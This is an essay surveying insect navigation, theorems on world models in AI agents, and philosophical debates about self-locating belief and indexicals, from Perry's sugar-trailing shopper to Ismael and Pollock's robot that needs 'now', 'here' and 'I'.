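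Bees may be better at using a familiar place. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) trained bumblebees to walk to a feeder in a featureless arena, with polarised light from above as their compass. They then turned the light pattern by 90 degrees and carried some bees straight to the feeder, so these bees had no outward walk to add up. The bees still set off in straight lines, mostly along the line that would have led home under the old pattern. With practice they stored a second vector that suited the new pattern, and they kept the old one. Patel and colleagues suggest that a bee could tie many such vectors to familiar places, forming a "vector map" with no central layout, and combine them when it needs a new route. The later experiments used only six and thirteen bees and didn't test whether bees combine vectors.

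In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), Randolf Menzel uses radar tracking and studies of the waggle dance, with which a returning bee directs others to food, to argue that honeybees have a richer map. He thinks they remember the landscape as a network of places and expect to see certain features when they follow a dance. But in *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* (2024), Menzel and Galizia concede that their experiments can't distinguish such a map from a separate homing vector stored for each known place. They prefer the map because they find it simpler and more flexible.

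In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) forced bees to fly through a tunnel that led them off course. When the bees came out, they turned at once towards the food, and so did recruits that had only followed a dance. Individual bees scattered widely around the right direction, which suggests that the vector gives only an approximate location. Path integration explains these turns without a map of the landscape. The recruits also show that an animal can take on a new goal it has never visited if it has a vector for it.

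Ants can find shortcuts with vectors alone, so a better test would be to carry an insect to a familiar place and see whether it sets off on a new direct route to another. Experimenters would have to make sure it couldn't steer by a distant view. Nobody has yet run this test under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees.

### Places that look alike, and new goals

An agent that acts directly on what it senses fails when two places look the same but require different actions. Roboticists call this perceptual aliasing. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example with three states and two actions. The first two states look identical, and the agent has to take a different action in each to reach the third. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation will never reach the third state,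 while one that chooses at random eventually will.

Choosing at random takes many more moves as the number of similar places grows. Suppose ten identical rooms stand in a row, each with a left door and a right door. One door leads on and the other leads back to the first room. An agent that knows the right sequence of doors and counts the rooms gets through in ten moves, while one that tosses a coin in every room needs 2,046 on average. The count is self-locating information because it identifies which of the ten rooms the agent is in.

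In Weinstein and colleagues' terms, labelling the rooms by how they look is not sufficient, because the same door can lead to different results from rooms with the same label. Splitting the label, so that those rooms get different ones, fixes this. An enactivist can describe this without saying that the agent represents its position, but the agent still needs an internal state that differs from room to room. A salt pan is an extreme case of aliasing because nearly every spot looks the same, and the ant tells them apart by its running vector.

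Systems without maps also tend to need new learning or new programming when their goal changes. *The Map's Design*, a 2025 review, describes an imaginary squirrel that finds an apple tree by going from a brick house to a tin shed and then to a wooden fence. If the squirrel leaves the tree by a new route, this chain of cues doesn't give it a flexible way to return. Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's visual routines by hand for one game, and engineers who worked with Brooks's layers found that a small change to a robot could require redesigning the whole controller. These difficulties fit Ismael's claim that such systems can't carry out complex plans over time, but they don't prove that the claim holds for every design without a map.

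### Maps that nobody built in

Agents that learn may also develop something like a map without anyone designing it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents by rewarding them for reaching a point at a given distance and direction. The agents could sense only their own movement, and their general-purpose neural networks included nothing that favoured mapping. The agents still reached the goal about 95% of the time in buildings they had never encountered. They followed walls, took shortcuts and drew on about 1,000 steps of past experience.

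The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories. The maps were selective, and their contents depended on the task. This is evidence that learning to navigate can produce a map even when the designer doesn't provide one. It doesn't show that every good navigator must have one.

Richens and colleagues try to prove something closer to that. They consider an agent that receives goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose that, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that one can then work out from its choices what each action is likely to do in each state. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

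√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore carry more accurate information about its world.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, and its goal is to bet correctly on how often the door will open in 100 pushes. Before pushing, it raises its left arm to bet on at most k openings or its right arm to bet on more than k. A good agent raises its right arm when k is 50 and its left when k is 90. It switches near 70, so an observer who tries different values of k can estimate how often the door opens without looking inside the robot.

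The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent must have at least two actions, must not choose at random, and must always observe the full state of the world, and its goals must have more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, so the theorem does not rule out simple reflexes like Brooks's lowest layer.

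Their result is a serious problem for the claim that all intelligent behaviour is possible without knowledge of how the world works, but less so for the claim that an agent doesn't need a map as a distinct part. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's policy encodes the model, but that they haven't shown the agent uses it to plan. A giant table of responses to every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, although nobody could build one for long goals.

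The theorem also doesn't show that an agent must keep its location separate from its model. The agent's location is part of the state, which the agent receives at every step, so it never has to work out or remember where it is. The mathematics does separate the changing state from the fixed probabilities, but Richens and colleagues chose to describe the world that way rather than deriving the separation from what the agent can do.

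Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't observe the full state, provided that δ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent works out which of the two bets is more likely to succeed, takes the matching first action and then moves at random. Given unlimited time, it will visit the right states often enough, though it may reach its goal without knowing that it has. The agent therefore needs objective information about its world, but not about where it is in that world.

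Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if delay were penalized, since moving at random would no longer be the best policy. It also fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent can meet every such goal without knowing anything about the world beyond its observations.

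## A shopper who does not know that he is making the mess

An agent can have all the objective information it needs and still do the wrong thing because it doesn't know which individual it is. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and back down the other. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

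Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Later he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess", and this seems to explain why he stopped. He argued that no other way of picking him out can replace the "I". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have led him to look in his cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, believing that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well.

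Descriptions have the same problem. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. But suppose he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead, and had forgotten both facts. His belief that the bearded philosopher in Safeway was making a mess would then be false, while his belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true, so they can't be the same belief.

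Even seeing himself might not have helped. Perry imagined mirrors at the ends of the counter that show the shopper his own reflection, which he mistakes for another shopper in the next aisle. He points at it and says, "He is making a mess." His belief is true and about the right person, but because he doesn't realize that he is that person, he pushes his cart faster to catch up.

### Ignorance and behaviour

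Egan and Titelbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish two arguments based on this story. The first is about ignorance. The shopper does not know that he is making the mess, and it seems that he could learn every objective fact about it and still not know this. The second is about behaviour. He acts differently after his discovery, although his objective beliefs need not have changed.

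An argument from ignorance relies on odd cases like that of Lingens, in which no objective fact could help. Examples for an argument from behaviour are common, because they require only two people who agree about the world but act differently.

*De Se Attitudes and Action* (Ninan 2019) develops Perry's example of the bear. A bear is chasing Al while Betty looks on. Both of them know this, want the bear to leave, and believe that it will leave if Al rolls up in a ball. Al rolls up in a ball and Betty doesn't. The example doesn't depend on ignorance, because neither of them is confused about who is who or has anything to discover. But Al would express his belief as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", while Betty would say "If you roll up in a ball".

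Desires can differ in the same way. Suppose Ann wants to lead and Ben wants to follow. They both prefer the worlds in which Ann leads and Ben follows, so they agree about how the world should be. But when they reach a door, Ann will go through first and Ben will wait for her.

### Two gods on two mountains

Lewis took the argument to its limit by imagining two gods who know every objective truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, so they can't tell from what they see where they are.

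Call their world w, the god on the tallest mountain T, and the god on the coldest mountain C. The gods have ruled out every world except w. If we leave out the time, which is the same for both, each god has two centred worlds left:

(w, T) and (w, C).

No objective claim can separate these two. Suppose a god has credence 1/2 that he is T, and let E be any objective truth about w. Then P(E) = 1, and conditionalizing on E gives

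P_new(I am T) = P(I am T and E) / P(E) = (1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

However many truths of this kind he learns, his credence stays at 1/2. To change it, he has to learn something that is true at one centre and false at the other, such as "Manna is leaving my hand". This statement has a probability of 1/2, so learning it raises his credence that he is T to (1/2) / (1/2), which is 1.

Haecceitists might say that the gods have missed an objective fact. These philosophers believe there could be a second world, v, exactly like w except that the two gods have swapped places. If so, a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on also doesn't know whether his world is w or v. Lewis replied that even if the god knew his world was w, he still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he was on.

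The gods' ignorance would matter if they had to act. Suppose they both want to stop the thunderbolts but keep the manna, and each can control only his own arm. C should stop throwing and T should carry on. But they have the same information and neither knows which god he is, so neither has a reason to act differently from the other.

### Three accounts of what is missing

Lewis concluded, against earlier philosophers, that the content of a belief is a property the believer ascribes to himself, or equivalently a set of centred worlds. When Al believes that a bear is chasing him, he ascribes to himself the property of being chased by a bear. Objective beliefs fit this scheme too. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Lewis said that all belief is self-locating, since even an encyclopedia helps its reader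 find out which possible world he lives in.

This account also makes sense of Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume. Lewis supposed that Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to what they believe. He wanted to say that the two men then believe the same thing, because he thought we assign contents to beliefs to describe states of the head by their causes and effects. On his account, both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, and Heimson is wrong because only Hume has it.

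A system built on Lewis's account could keep everything it knows in one list of centred worlds, like the eight that Ann could not rule out. The two kinds of information remove different entries from the list, but Lewis's theory does not require the system to store them separately. Ismael's claim about storage therefore needs other support, such as the trouble that comes from mixing a ship's movements into its record of the coast.

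Perry left the content of belief alone and distinguished it from the state the believer is in. What someone believes depends on both the state and the situation:

what is believed = f(belief state, who is in it, and when).

Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, and they will all look in their own carts, but each of them believes something about a different person. Conversely, the shopper with the mirror believes the same thing about John Perry before and after his discovery, but afterwards he believes it by being in a different state.

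On this account, a system has to keep changing some of its states to go on believing the same things. Perry's professor is first in a state he would express as "The meeting will begin", then "The meeting is beginning", and later "The meeting has begun". Throughout, he believes of noon that the meeting begins then, but the first state leads him to prepare, the second to set off and the third to apologise. If he loses track of the time, his states don't change and his beliefs become false. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes up after twenty years still believing that he is a young man. Unless a system marks which of its states depend on the time, it can't identify which ones to change after a long sleep.

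Torre (2018), in *In Defense of De Se Content*, argues that Perry's belief states effectively have content, although Perry doesn't call it that. These states explain what different believers have in common, and some represent a person's predicament better than others. If this is right, Perry and Lewis disagree mainly about which of two things to call "content". The choice matters little to someone designing a system, because the system needs a state whose truth depends on who is in it and when, whichever term the designer uses.

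Robert Stalnaker tried to do without special contents, partly because they make communication harder to explain. If Al tells Betty that a bear is chasing him and she believes him, she ought to believe what he believes. On Lewis's account, if she took on the same belief, she would think that a bear was chasing her. Defenders of Lewis can reply that she comes to believe something related, such as that a bear is chasing the man talking to her.

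*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* sets out Stalnaker's theory formally. He uses centred worlds to describe a believer's situation, but adds the constraint that in any world she can't rule out, there is only one individual she might be. So if she doesn't know who she is, she doesn't know which world she is in either. This makes Lewis's two gods impossible.

The paper applies the theory to Lingens using a model with two worlds. In the actual world, the hungry man in the library is Lingens. In the other, the hungry man is Perry, while Lingens is somewhere else and has just eaten. Lingens can't tell which world he is in. He knows that he is hungry, because in both worlds the man he might be is hungry, but he doesn't know that Lingens is hungry.

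This works well for most real cases of being lost. A complete description of a world includes where its ships are, so a world where the ship is in the north cove differs objectively from one where it is in the south cove. A crew that can't tell in the fog which cove it is in can draw a map for each possibility, with one dot on each. Stalnaker's theory still needs the dots, though. Lingens's two worlds can represent his predicament only because the model also specifies which man he would be in each.

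Torre objects that Stalnaker can't keep his simple account of agreement. Suppose Boris is in the basement and Albert is in the kitchen. Stalnaker says that Boris's belief that he himself is in the basement has the same content as Albert's belief that Boris is there, and that only their situations differ. But if Boris forgot who he was, he could believe that Boris was in the basement without believing that he himself was. Boris's two possible beliefs concern the same person at the same time, so the situation can't explain the difference between them, and Stalnaker accepts that their contents differ. So when Boris and Albert both believe "Boris is in the basement", they believe different things.

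*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* finds another difficulty. Stalnaker accepts the principle that if someone doesn't believe something, they believe that they don't. The amnesiac Lingens doesn't believe that Lingens has eaten. But for all he can tell, Lingens is someone elsewhere who does believe it, so the amnesiac doesn't believe that Lingens lacks this belief. The principle therefore fails if we refer to people by name in the most straightforward way. The problem disappears in a language whose only word for a person is "I". This suggests that a system that tracks its own ignorance needs a way to mark that ignorance as its own, even if all its contents are objective.

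### A private name instead of "I"

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revision of her 1990 paper, Millikan (2021) argues that a private name can take the place of an inner "I". To interpret an indexical, one has to look at its context. If a postcard from Barcelona reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", you can't tell who is going to Rome until you find out who wrote it. Millikan's thought of herself is different because she never has to check whose head it is in. She calls it "@RM" and compares it to a proper name. It differs from other names in its connection to her abilities, because it stands for the person whose behaviour she knows how to control directly.

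Millikan suspects that people often act without representing themselves at all. Someone who thinks "And now to bed" doesn't mention who is going. A honeybee's dance shows where the nectar is relative to the hive and the sun, although no part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun. Similarly, a person can see how far away a church is and walk towards it without perceiving their own legs. The desert ant's vector seems to be another example, since nothing in it needs to stand for the ant.

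Time is harder for Millikan, because the same thinker thinks of many different times as "now". She compares the professor's thought to the tail splash with which a beaver warns of danger. The time of the splash represents the time of the danger, much as one centimetre on a full-size sewing pattern represents one centimetre. Likewise, the time at which the professor thinks "The meeting is now" represents the time of the meeting. She concludes that the thought isn't indexical. But the professor can't keep it until the evening without making it false, just as a beaver can't save today's splash to report tomorrow's danger. A system would still have to treat such thoughts differently from dated records.

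In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, a reply to his critics, Perry (2022) says he never claimed that people need indexicals in their heads. He imagines Jane, who tells her office-mate Fred that her committee meets at noon. Later she looks at her watch, says that the meeting starts now, and dashes off. The word "now" is essential because it lets Fred work out why she left at that moment, but Jane doesn't need an inner word for "now".

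Perry gives a similar account of perception and action. A man in a bar sees a waiter put a full mug of beer on the table. He learns that there is a mug in front of him, reaches out and drinks, without mentally representing himself. The same movement works for anyone in the same position relative to a mug. Perry thinks evolution favoured this arrangement because it lets one design serve millions of animals in different places.

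Perry and Millikan agree that an agent can act on what it perceives without an inner "I". The shopper makes his mistake because he also has information about himself under a description, "the shopper with the torn sack", and doesn't realise that he is that shopper. A creature that stored no such descriptions could not make this mistake, but it also couldn't use anything it had read or heard about itself.

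### Superman in the supermarket

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that the shopper's ignorance is special. They tell a parallel story about a man who pushes his cart down the aisle looking for Clark Kent, to tell Kent that he is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman but can't find Kent. When he realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. His new belief explains why he acts differently, as in Perry's story, but it isn't a belief about himself.

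Both stories resemble a puzzle that goes back to Frege. A rational person can accept that Mark Twain was a writer while denying that Samuel Clemens was, although they are the same man. If philosophers need a theory of such cases anyway, perhaps it will also cover the shopper, and they won't need a separate theory of self-locating belief. Ofra Magidor argued along similar lines in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015).

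Egan and Titelbaum reply that a general theory can still recognise distinct kinds of belief. Suppose the right theory says that people believe things under different guises, so that someone can believe something about Superman under a Superman guise or a Clark Kent guise. To make his discovery, the shopper still needs to believe something under a first-person guise, rather than under the guise of a name, a description or "that man". The first-person guise is a special category even if the same theory explains all the guises.

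Ninan grants that the Superman story matches Perry's, and bases his case on the bear example, where nobody is confused about identity. Al and Betty both want the bear to leave, and Ninan asks whether Betty could have a belief that is true in the same circumstances as Al's and would also lead her to do what he does.

| What Betty might believe | True in the same circumstances as Al's belief? | Would it lead her to roll up? |
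|---|---|---|
| If you roll up, the bear will leave (said to Al) | Yes | No |
| If Al rolls up, the bear will leave | Yes | No |
| If the man in the red hat rolls up, the bear will leave | Yes | No |
| If I roll up, the bear will leave | No | Yes |

No belief of Betty's meets both conditions, but an objective belief can have a counterpart that does. Suppose Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and goes to Elmira because he believes the grave is there. Diane can have a belief that is true in the same circumstances and would lead her to do the same, namely the one she would express in Carl's words. She might think of the writer as Samuel Clemens and look for Mark Twain's grave in Poughkeepsie, but she doesn't have to. Ninan's hypothesis is that every objective belief can be matched in both respects by somebody else's, while many self-locating beliefs can't. He thinks his examples make this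 plausible but don't prove it.

If he is right, objective information is the kind that one system can copy to another without changing its truth or its effect on action. A captain can copy a chart from another ship and steer by it. If he also copies the pin that marks the other ship's position, he will steer from the wrong place. Relabelling the pin with the other ship's name makes it accurate, but he still can't use it to steer his own ship.

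Torre reaches a similar conclusion by a short proof. He calls a proposition globally portable if it has the same truth value everywhere in a world and anyone with the necessary concepts and abilities can believe it. Suppose David's trousers are on fire, and he is ready to say "My trousers are on fire" while Susan, standing next to him, is not. Suppose also that the difference between them is that David believes a portable proposition P. P is true, and because it is portable, Susan could believe it too and be right. Her beliefs would then match David's in the relevant way, so she would also be ready to say "My trousers are on fire", which is false when she says it. So P can't explain the difference. David's belief must have a content that only he can believe, as Frege held, or one that is true for some people and false for others, as Lewis held. The proof assumes, however, that a difference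 in what people say and do must come from a difference in what they believe, which Cappelen and Dever deny.

### Can abilities explain the difference?

Cappelen and Dever begin with a god who acts just by thinking. The god thinks "The door is closed", and the door closes. The god seems to act intentionally without any information about which individual it is. If so, not every possible agent needs self-locating beliefs.

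Humans can't do everything just by thinking it, so Cappelen and Dever add an "action centre", which is like a switchboard that contains all the actions available to the agent. The agent's beliefs and desires produce requests, and if a request matches an available action, the agent performs it. When David's trousers are on fire, he and Susan can have the same objective beliefs and the same desire, which produce the same request, "David rolls". Only David's switchboard contains that action, so only he rolls. Cappelen and Dever say that an agent doesn't need to know or believe that an action is available.

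Torre tests this by giving Susan the same ability. Unknown to her, a wireless link connects her brain to the part of David's brain that controls his movements, so she can make him roll. She now has the same objective beliefs, desire and available action as David, but she still doesn't make him roll because she doesn't know she can. In Torre's more ordinary case, people wait outside a locked classroom for someone to open it while one of them unknowingly has the key in his pocket.

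Cappelen and Dever could question how the link works. If Susan's thought "David rolls" directly triggered his muscles, he would roll, much as the god's door closes. Susan would be surprised, but the switchboard would have worked as they describe. The classroom example is harder to explain this way, but they could say that using a key one has forgotten about isn't an action the switchboard can perform directly. Torre's examples show that people don't usually use abilities they are unaware of, but not that an agent couldn't have such a switchboard.

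The switchboard seems to help Lewis's gods, but only if C's switchboard already connects the description "the god on the coldest mountain" with C's own arm. If both gods then think "The god on the coldest mountain stops throwing", C's switchboard contains that action and T's doesn't. C stops, T carries on, and the thunderbolts end without either god finding out who he is. The connection takes the place of the information C lacked, but it is in his wiring and not among his beliefs.

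An agent that chooses among plans needs more than this. Suppose Susan considers every way to put out the fire and decides that the best is for David to roll. Her switchboard finds no match, so she does nothing. If she instead sent her plans to the switchboard in order of preference until one matched, she would run for the fire extinguisher.

That solution breaks down when a plan has several steps. Suppose the extinguisher is in a cupboard that only David can unlock, and there is a bucket of water further away. Susan sends the plan "Susan runs to the cupboard, someone unlocks it, Susan takes the extinguisher". She can take the first step, so she runs to the cupboard and then discovers that she can't unlock it. To choose the bucket in time, she has to know before she starts which steps she can take herself. She also has to treat David's actions as things to predict or influence, and her own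 as things to choose. She can shout to him to roll if she recognises that he may or may not do it, but if she treats his rolling as one of her own options, she will plan around something she can't bring about directly.

So a planner needs information about its abilities while it plans. The switchboard alone can't provide it, because it responds only when the agent is about to act. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the information can be entirely objective. Susan might store "Susan can run" and "Only David can unlock the cupboard", and her planner might be built to choose among actions whose descriptions begin with "Susan". Nothing in the planner would have to mean "I". This is close to Millikan's private name, and it seems a good design as long as the planner always uses the right name.

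Planning with only objective information fails when the agent can be wrong about which name is its own. If Susan loses her memory and reads a file that says "Susan can make David roll", she won't use this ability until she connects the name in the file with the person whose actions she is choosing. More objective information in the file will help her make the connection only if she already knows something about her own situation that she can match with it. The same is true of the shopper, who doesn't know that he is "the shopper with the torn sack". A planner that can learn about itself from outside therefore needs to represent which abilities are its own, in a form that it can correct. It doesn't follow that the planner needs an indexical word for this, or that Lewis was right about content. Ninan points out that even if every explanation of action included a self-locating belief, this alone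 would tell us little about the contents of such beliefs.

Egan and Titelbaum similarly distinguish possible agents from actual people. They suggest that humans might be unable to act intentionally without self-locating attitudes even if a god could, and they ask whether this is a question for psychology. They also note that a person's hopes and plans focus heavily on what happens to one individual and what that individual can do. Theories that include self-locating beliefs may be the best available explanation of this pattern, but a theory without them might also explain it.

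The switchboard works less well for time than for identity. In *Temporal indexicals are essential* (2019), Morgan finds one popular argument for the necessity of "I"-thoughts unpersuasive, partly because it assumes that they are indexical, but argues that thoughts about times provide a better case. Susan's planner could use one fixed name for her all her life, but any fixed name for the present moment would soon be wrong. Cappelen and Dever could say that the action "the professor leaves at noon" becomes available only at noon, so he leaves when his switchboard finds a match. But if he has to prepare his notes first, he needs to know how long he has left, so he needs a clock that he can check and, if it has stopped, reset.

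## A robot designed from scratch that needs "now", "here" and "I"

Perry's shopper already thinks in terms of "I", and the dispute is about what he would lack without it. Ismael and Pollock instead ask what a designer would have to build into a robot for it to do the kind of thinking people do, and at what point it would need a special symbol for the present time, its own place or itself. They assume that the robot reasons with internal symbols. It adopts goals, works out how to achieve them, and carries out the plan it prefers.

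### From a chess program to "now"

Their simplest design is a program that chooses chess moves by reasoning about them. Real chess programs work differently, but one could be built this way in OSCAR, Pollock's general reasoning program. The chess program's goal is a future winning position, so it has to represent which positions can follow which. It also has to mark the position currently on the board. It can do both without a symbol for any time, because a sentence such as "The position is B" marks the present position by its tense. The program doesn't need "here" either, since it has only one board to think about.

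An agent needs more than this once it has to know how long things take. To boil an egg for seven minutes, it has to record when the water boiled, say at 8:02, and compare that with the current time. Ismael and Pollock think that durations give an agent its first reason to name times. Once it can name them, it can use the present tense to define "now" as the time it is, or use "now" to define the present tense. It has to start with one of them, because no fixed description keeps picking out the present. "The time on the kitchen clock" doesn't help, since the clock shows many times in a day and the agent needs the one it shows now.

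An agent that writes "now" into its records has to keep correcting them. The computer scientist Haythem Ismail, in *Now*, describes a remedy that Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque (1995) suggested in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*. The agent replaces "now" in every record with a name for that moment, such as t₁, and adds one equation, now = t₁. As time passes, it has to change only the equation. The ship's computer did the same for place by leaving its list of landmarks unchanged and keeping a running total of the ship's movements.

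Ismail objects that such an agent keeps erasing its beliefs about the time, and that it needs special rules to stop the equation from putting "now" back into the other records. In his own design, all the agent's beliefs are dated, and a variable at a lower level, closer to the sensors and motors, holds the name of the current time. A standing instruction to leave the building whenever the fire alarm sounds, for example, takes effect only if the agent believes that the alarm is sounding at the time named in the variable. Ismail disagrees with Lespérance and Levesque about where "now" belongs, but both designs keep the dated records separate from the one entry that changes. This gives Ismael's claim about storage some support from engineering, though it doesn't show that no other design would work.

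### Moving sensors and "here"

An agent that sees through cameras fixed in the corners of a ceiling can give everything in the room a position in one coordinate system and share that system with other agents there. A robot that carries its camera around has to start with the distance and direction of each object from the camera, so it needs symbols for the origin of these coordinates and for the directions "in front" and "up".

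Ismael and Pollock argue that the robot can't define these symbols by objects in the world. It can't define "here" as two metres from the door, for example, because it has to see the door before it can think about it, and it sees the door at a certain distance and direction from here. The robot can ask where "here" is and work out that it is in the kitchen only after it has learned a good deal about its surroundings.

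People have more than one such origin. Sight locates objects relative to the eyes, and touch locates them relative to the body. When someone looks back over her shoulder, the things in front of her eyes are behind the rest of her body. She can combine what she sees with what she feels only because she also senses how her head is turned. A robot with a camera and separate feelers would need joint sensors for the same reason.

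Perry leaves "here" off the list of indispensable indexicals, because it just means "where I am now". Ismael and Pollock find that definition plausible for an agent that already has "I". They deny that directions can be defined the same way, since "in front of me" uses the direction it is meant to define. So a designer might save a symbol by dropping "here", but the robot would still need to mark which way it is facing, as a navigator does.

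### Personal goals and "I"

A robot that only watched the world could manage with "now" and "here". Ismael and Pollock think it needs "I" when it has goals for itself, such as keeping its own battery charged. Its designer could try to avoid "I" by giving the robot a description of itself. If it is the first type 17 robot ever built, and is certain to remain the only thing that fits that description, the designer can give it the goal that the first type 17 robot should have a full battery. The robot can then plan for this goal like any other, provided it also has built-in knowledge of how to achieve it.

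But suppose the factory had scrapped an earlier type 17 after a failed test. Then nothing now in use fits the description, and a robot following its goal has no reason to charge its own battery. If the earlier robot is still working in another building, the description fits that robot instead, and ours should go and charge it. The designer can prevent such failures only by knowing in advance what the robot will encounter.

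The same trick is even riskier in perception. A designer could have the robot record every object's position relative to "the first type 17 robot" instead of "here". If the robot found out that nothing fitted the description, it would have to give up everything it had learned by looking. The designer could forbid it to check whether the description fits, but Ismael and Pollock point out that the phrase would then no longer work as a description. It would be a label that the program always treats as referring to the robot itself, much like the private name Millikan proposed.

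The need for "I" comes from learning as well as from goals. To plan, a robot has to know what it can do and what will happen if it does it. A simple robot could have this knowledge built in, but one whose parts wear out or whose skills improve has to learn it from experience. If its gripper has closed on a cup in 48 of 50 attempts, it can expect the next attempt to work. It has to count only the times it tried to close the gripper, not the times somebody else pushed it shut. Ismael and Pollock conclude that it needs some way of registering what it is trying to do, and memories of what it did before.

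They therefore set fairly narrow conditions for needing "I". An agent needs it for its goals if those goals are varied and give the agent itself a special role, and if its surroundings are too unpredictable for evolution or a designer to fix a description in advance. They argue that even an agent with no personal goals needs "I" to reason about what it can do intentionally.

The argument from abilities seems to work only if the robot also has records of other robots' attempts. If its log contains only its own attempts, the robot doesn't have to record who made them, and an entry can read "Tried to grip, succeeded". Once it downloads the logs of twenty other robots, some with stronger grippers, it has to mark which attempts were its own.

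### An agent that isn't anywhere

Ismael and Pollock describe an agent that has an "I" but no view about where it is. Its cameras sit in the corners of a room, its computer is a box on the ceiling, and it acts through robot hands on little electric carts. The cameras show the carts among the other objects in the room, and nothing in the picture marks any of them as the agent's.

The agent can still find out which hands are its own. When it sends a command, it uses sensors in the hands to detect how they are moving, then looks on camera for a pair moving the same way. It can then learn that backing them up to a wall socket relieves its "hunger" by recharging their batteries. It needs to know that it is hungry and what it is doing, but it never needs to know where it is. If someone asked, it could point to the hands, the box or perhaps the city power plant that supplies the box, and it would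 have no reason to prefer one answer.

This agent complicates the idea that planning with an objective model requires a system to locate itself in the model, because it plans well but has no location. It still has to keep track of where its hands are and treat them differently from other moving things, because it can control them. In the formula for the ship's course, plan(M, x, g), x would stand for the positions of the hands. An agent has to locate in its model whatever moves and carries out its commands, which in a ship or a person happens to be the whole body.

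### A name tag or a stamp of the feet

Paul Teller argues in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical* that robots can do the shopper's job using only third-person descriptions. His robots are painted different colours and move around a grid with mirrors on every side, so each can see all of them, including itself. A message board displays orders such as "Red robot: move to B5" and alerts such as "The red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag". Each robot must respond to the messages about itself and ignore the rest.

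In one version, each robot has a memory register containing the name of its colour, and it responds when the colour in the message matches. In the other, the robot has no such register. When a message arrives, it stamps its feet, looks in the mirrors to see which colour of robot just stamped, and compares that colour with the message. Teller arranges things so that only one robot moves at a time. If the red robot has to go to the green one, it finds that the green robot is at F11, stamps its feet, sees that the red robot is at B5, and computes the moves from B5 to F11.

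The two versions fail in different ways. If someone repaints the red robot blue and doesn't change its register, it will follow the wrong orders from then on. A robot that stamps its feet will notice the new colour, but it will make mistakes if another robot stamps at the same moment. It could guard against this by stamping in a random rhythm and looking for the robot that matches. The fixed-camera agent found its hands the same way. This method works because the robot's own commands cause the stamping it sees.

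Ismael (2011), in *Responses to Symposiasts*, agrees with Teller that an agent can act without the first person. She thinks his robots illustrate her own view that indexicals link information tied to the agent's situation with information that isn't, and do not describe a special kind of fact. The argument she made earlier with Pollock mostly still holds after this concession. They had said that, strictly speaking, a robot's designer must supply a symbol in the computer that the program treats in special ways. Teller's register is such a symbol, and his foot-stamping routine produces a new one each time. Ismail similarly says that "I" in a private inner language is just a constant, because it always stands for the same thinker.

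### Can "I" do its job and refer to nothing?

Ismael and Pollock use their explanation of what "I" is for to argue that it may not refer to anything. They start from the principle that what a symbol refers to depends on how the agent reasons with it and how the agent's body is placed in the world. The robot combines "I am hungry", "I am facing the socket" and "I can roll forward" because "I" occurs in all three. They say it would combine them in the same way whether or not "I" referred to anything.

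They then look for something physical that it could stand for:

- If surgeons gradually exchanged all the major body parts of two accident-prone people, neither person would conclude that he had become the other, so "I" doesn't seem to refer to the body.
- If a creature had eyes on three-foot stalks, it would naturally take itself to be at the point it sees from, which might be empty air.
- If technicians replaced the fixed-camera agent's hands every night, it would still remember making plans the day before, so it can't be its hands.

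That leaves something non-physical, but the builders put in only physical parts, and a non-physical self would explain nothing about how the robot behaves. So the robot's "I" refers to nothing, and its belief "I exist" is false. People seem to have the same architecture, which suggests that their belief is false too. Ismael and Pollock call this view nolipsism. They don't endorse it, because they think nobody can rationally believe "I don't exist".

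The function of "I" in the robot's reasoning is weak grounds for concluding that "I" doesn't refer. The robot's program would handle its symbol for the wall socket in the same way if there were no socket, and nobody would infer from this that the symbol never refers to one. By Ismael and Pollock's own principle, the robot's place in the world matters as well as its reasoning. When the robot concludes "I am a metre from the socket" and rolls forward a metre, it reaches the socket only if a particular machine was a metre away. That machine is a good candidate for what "I" refers to.

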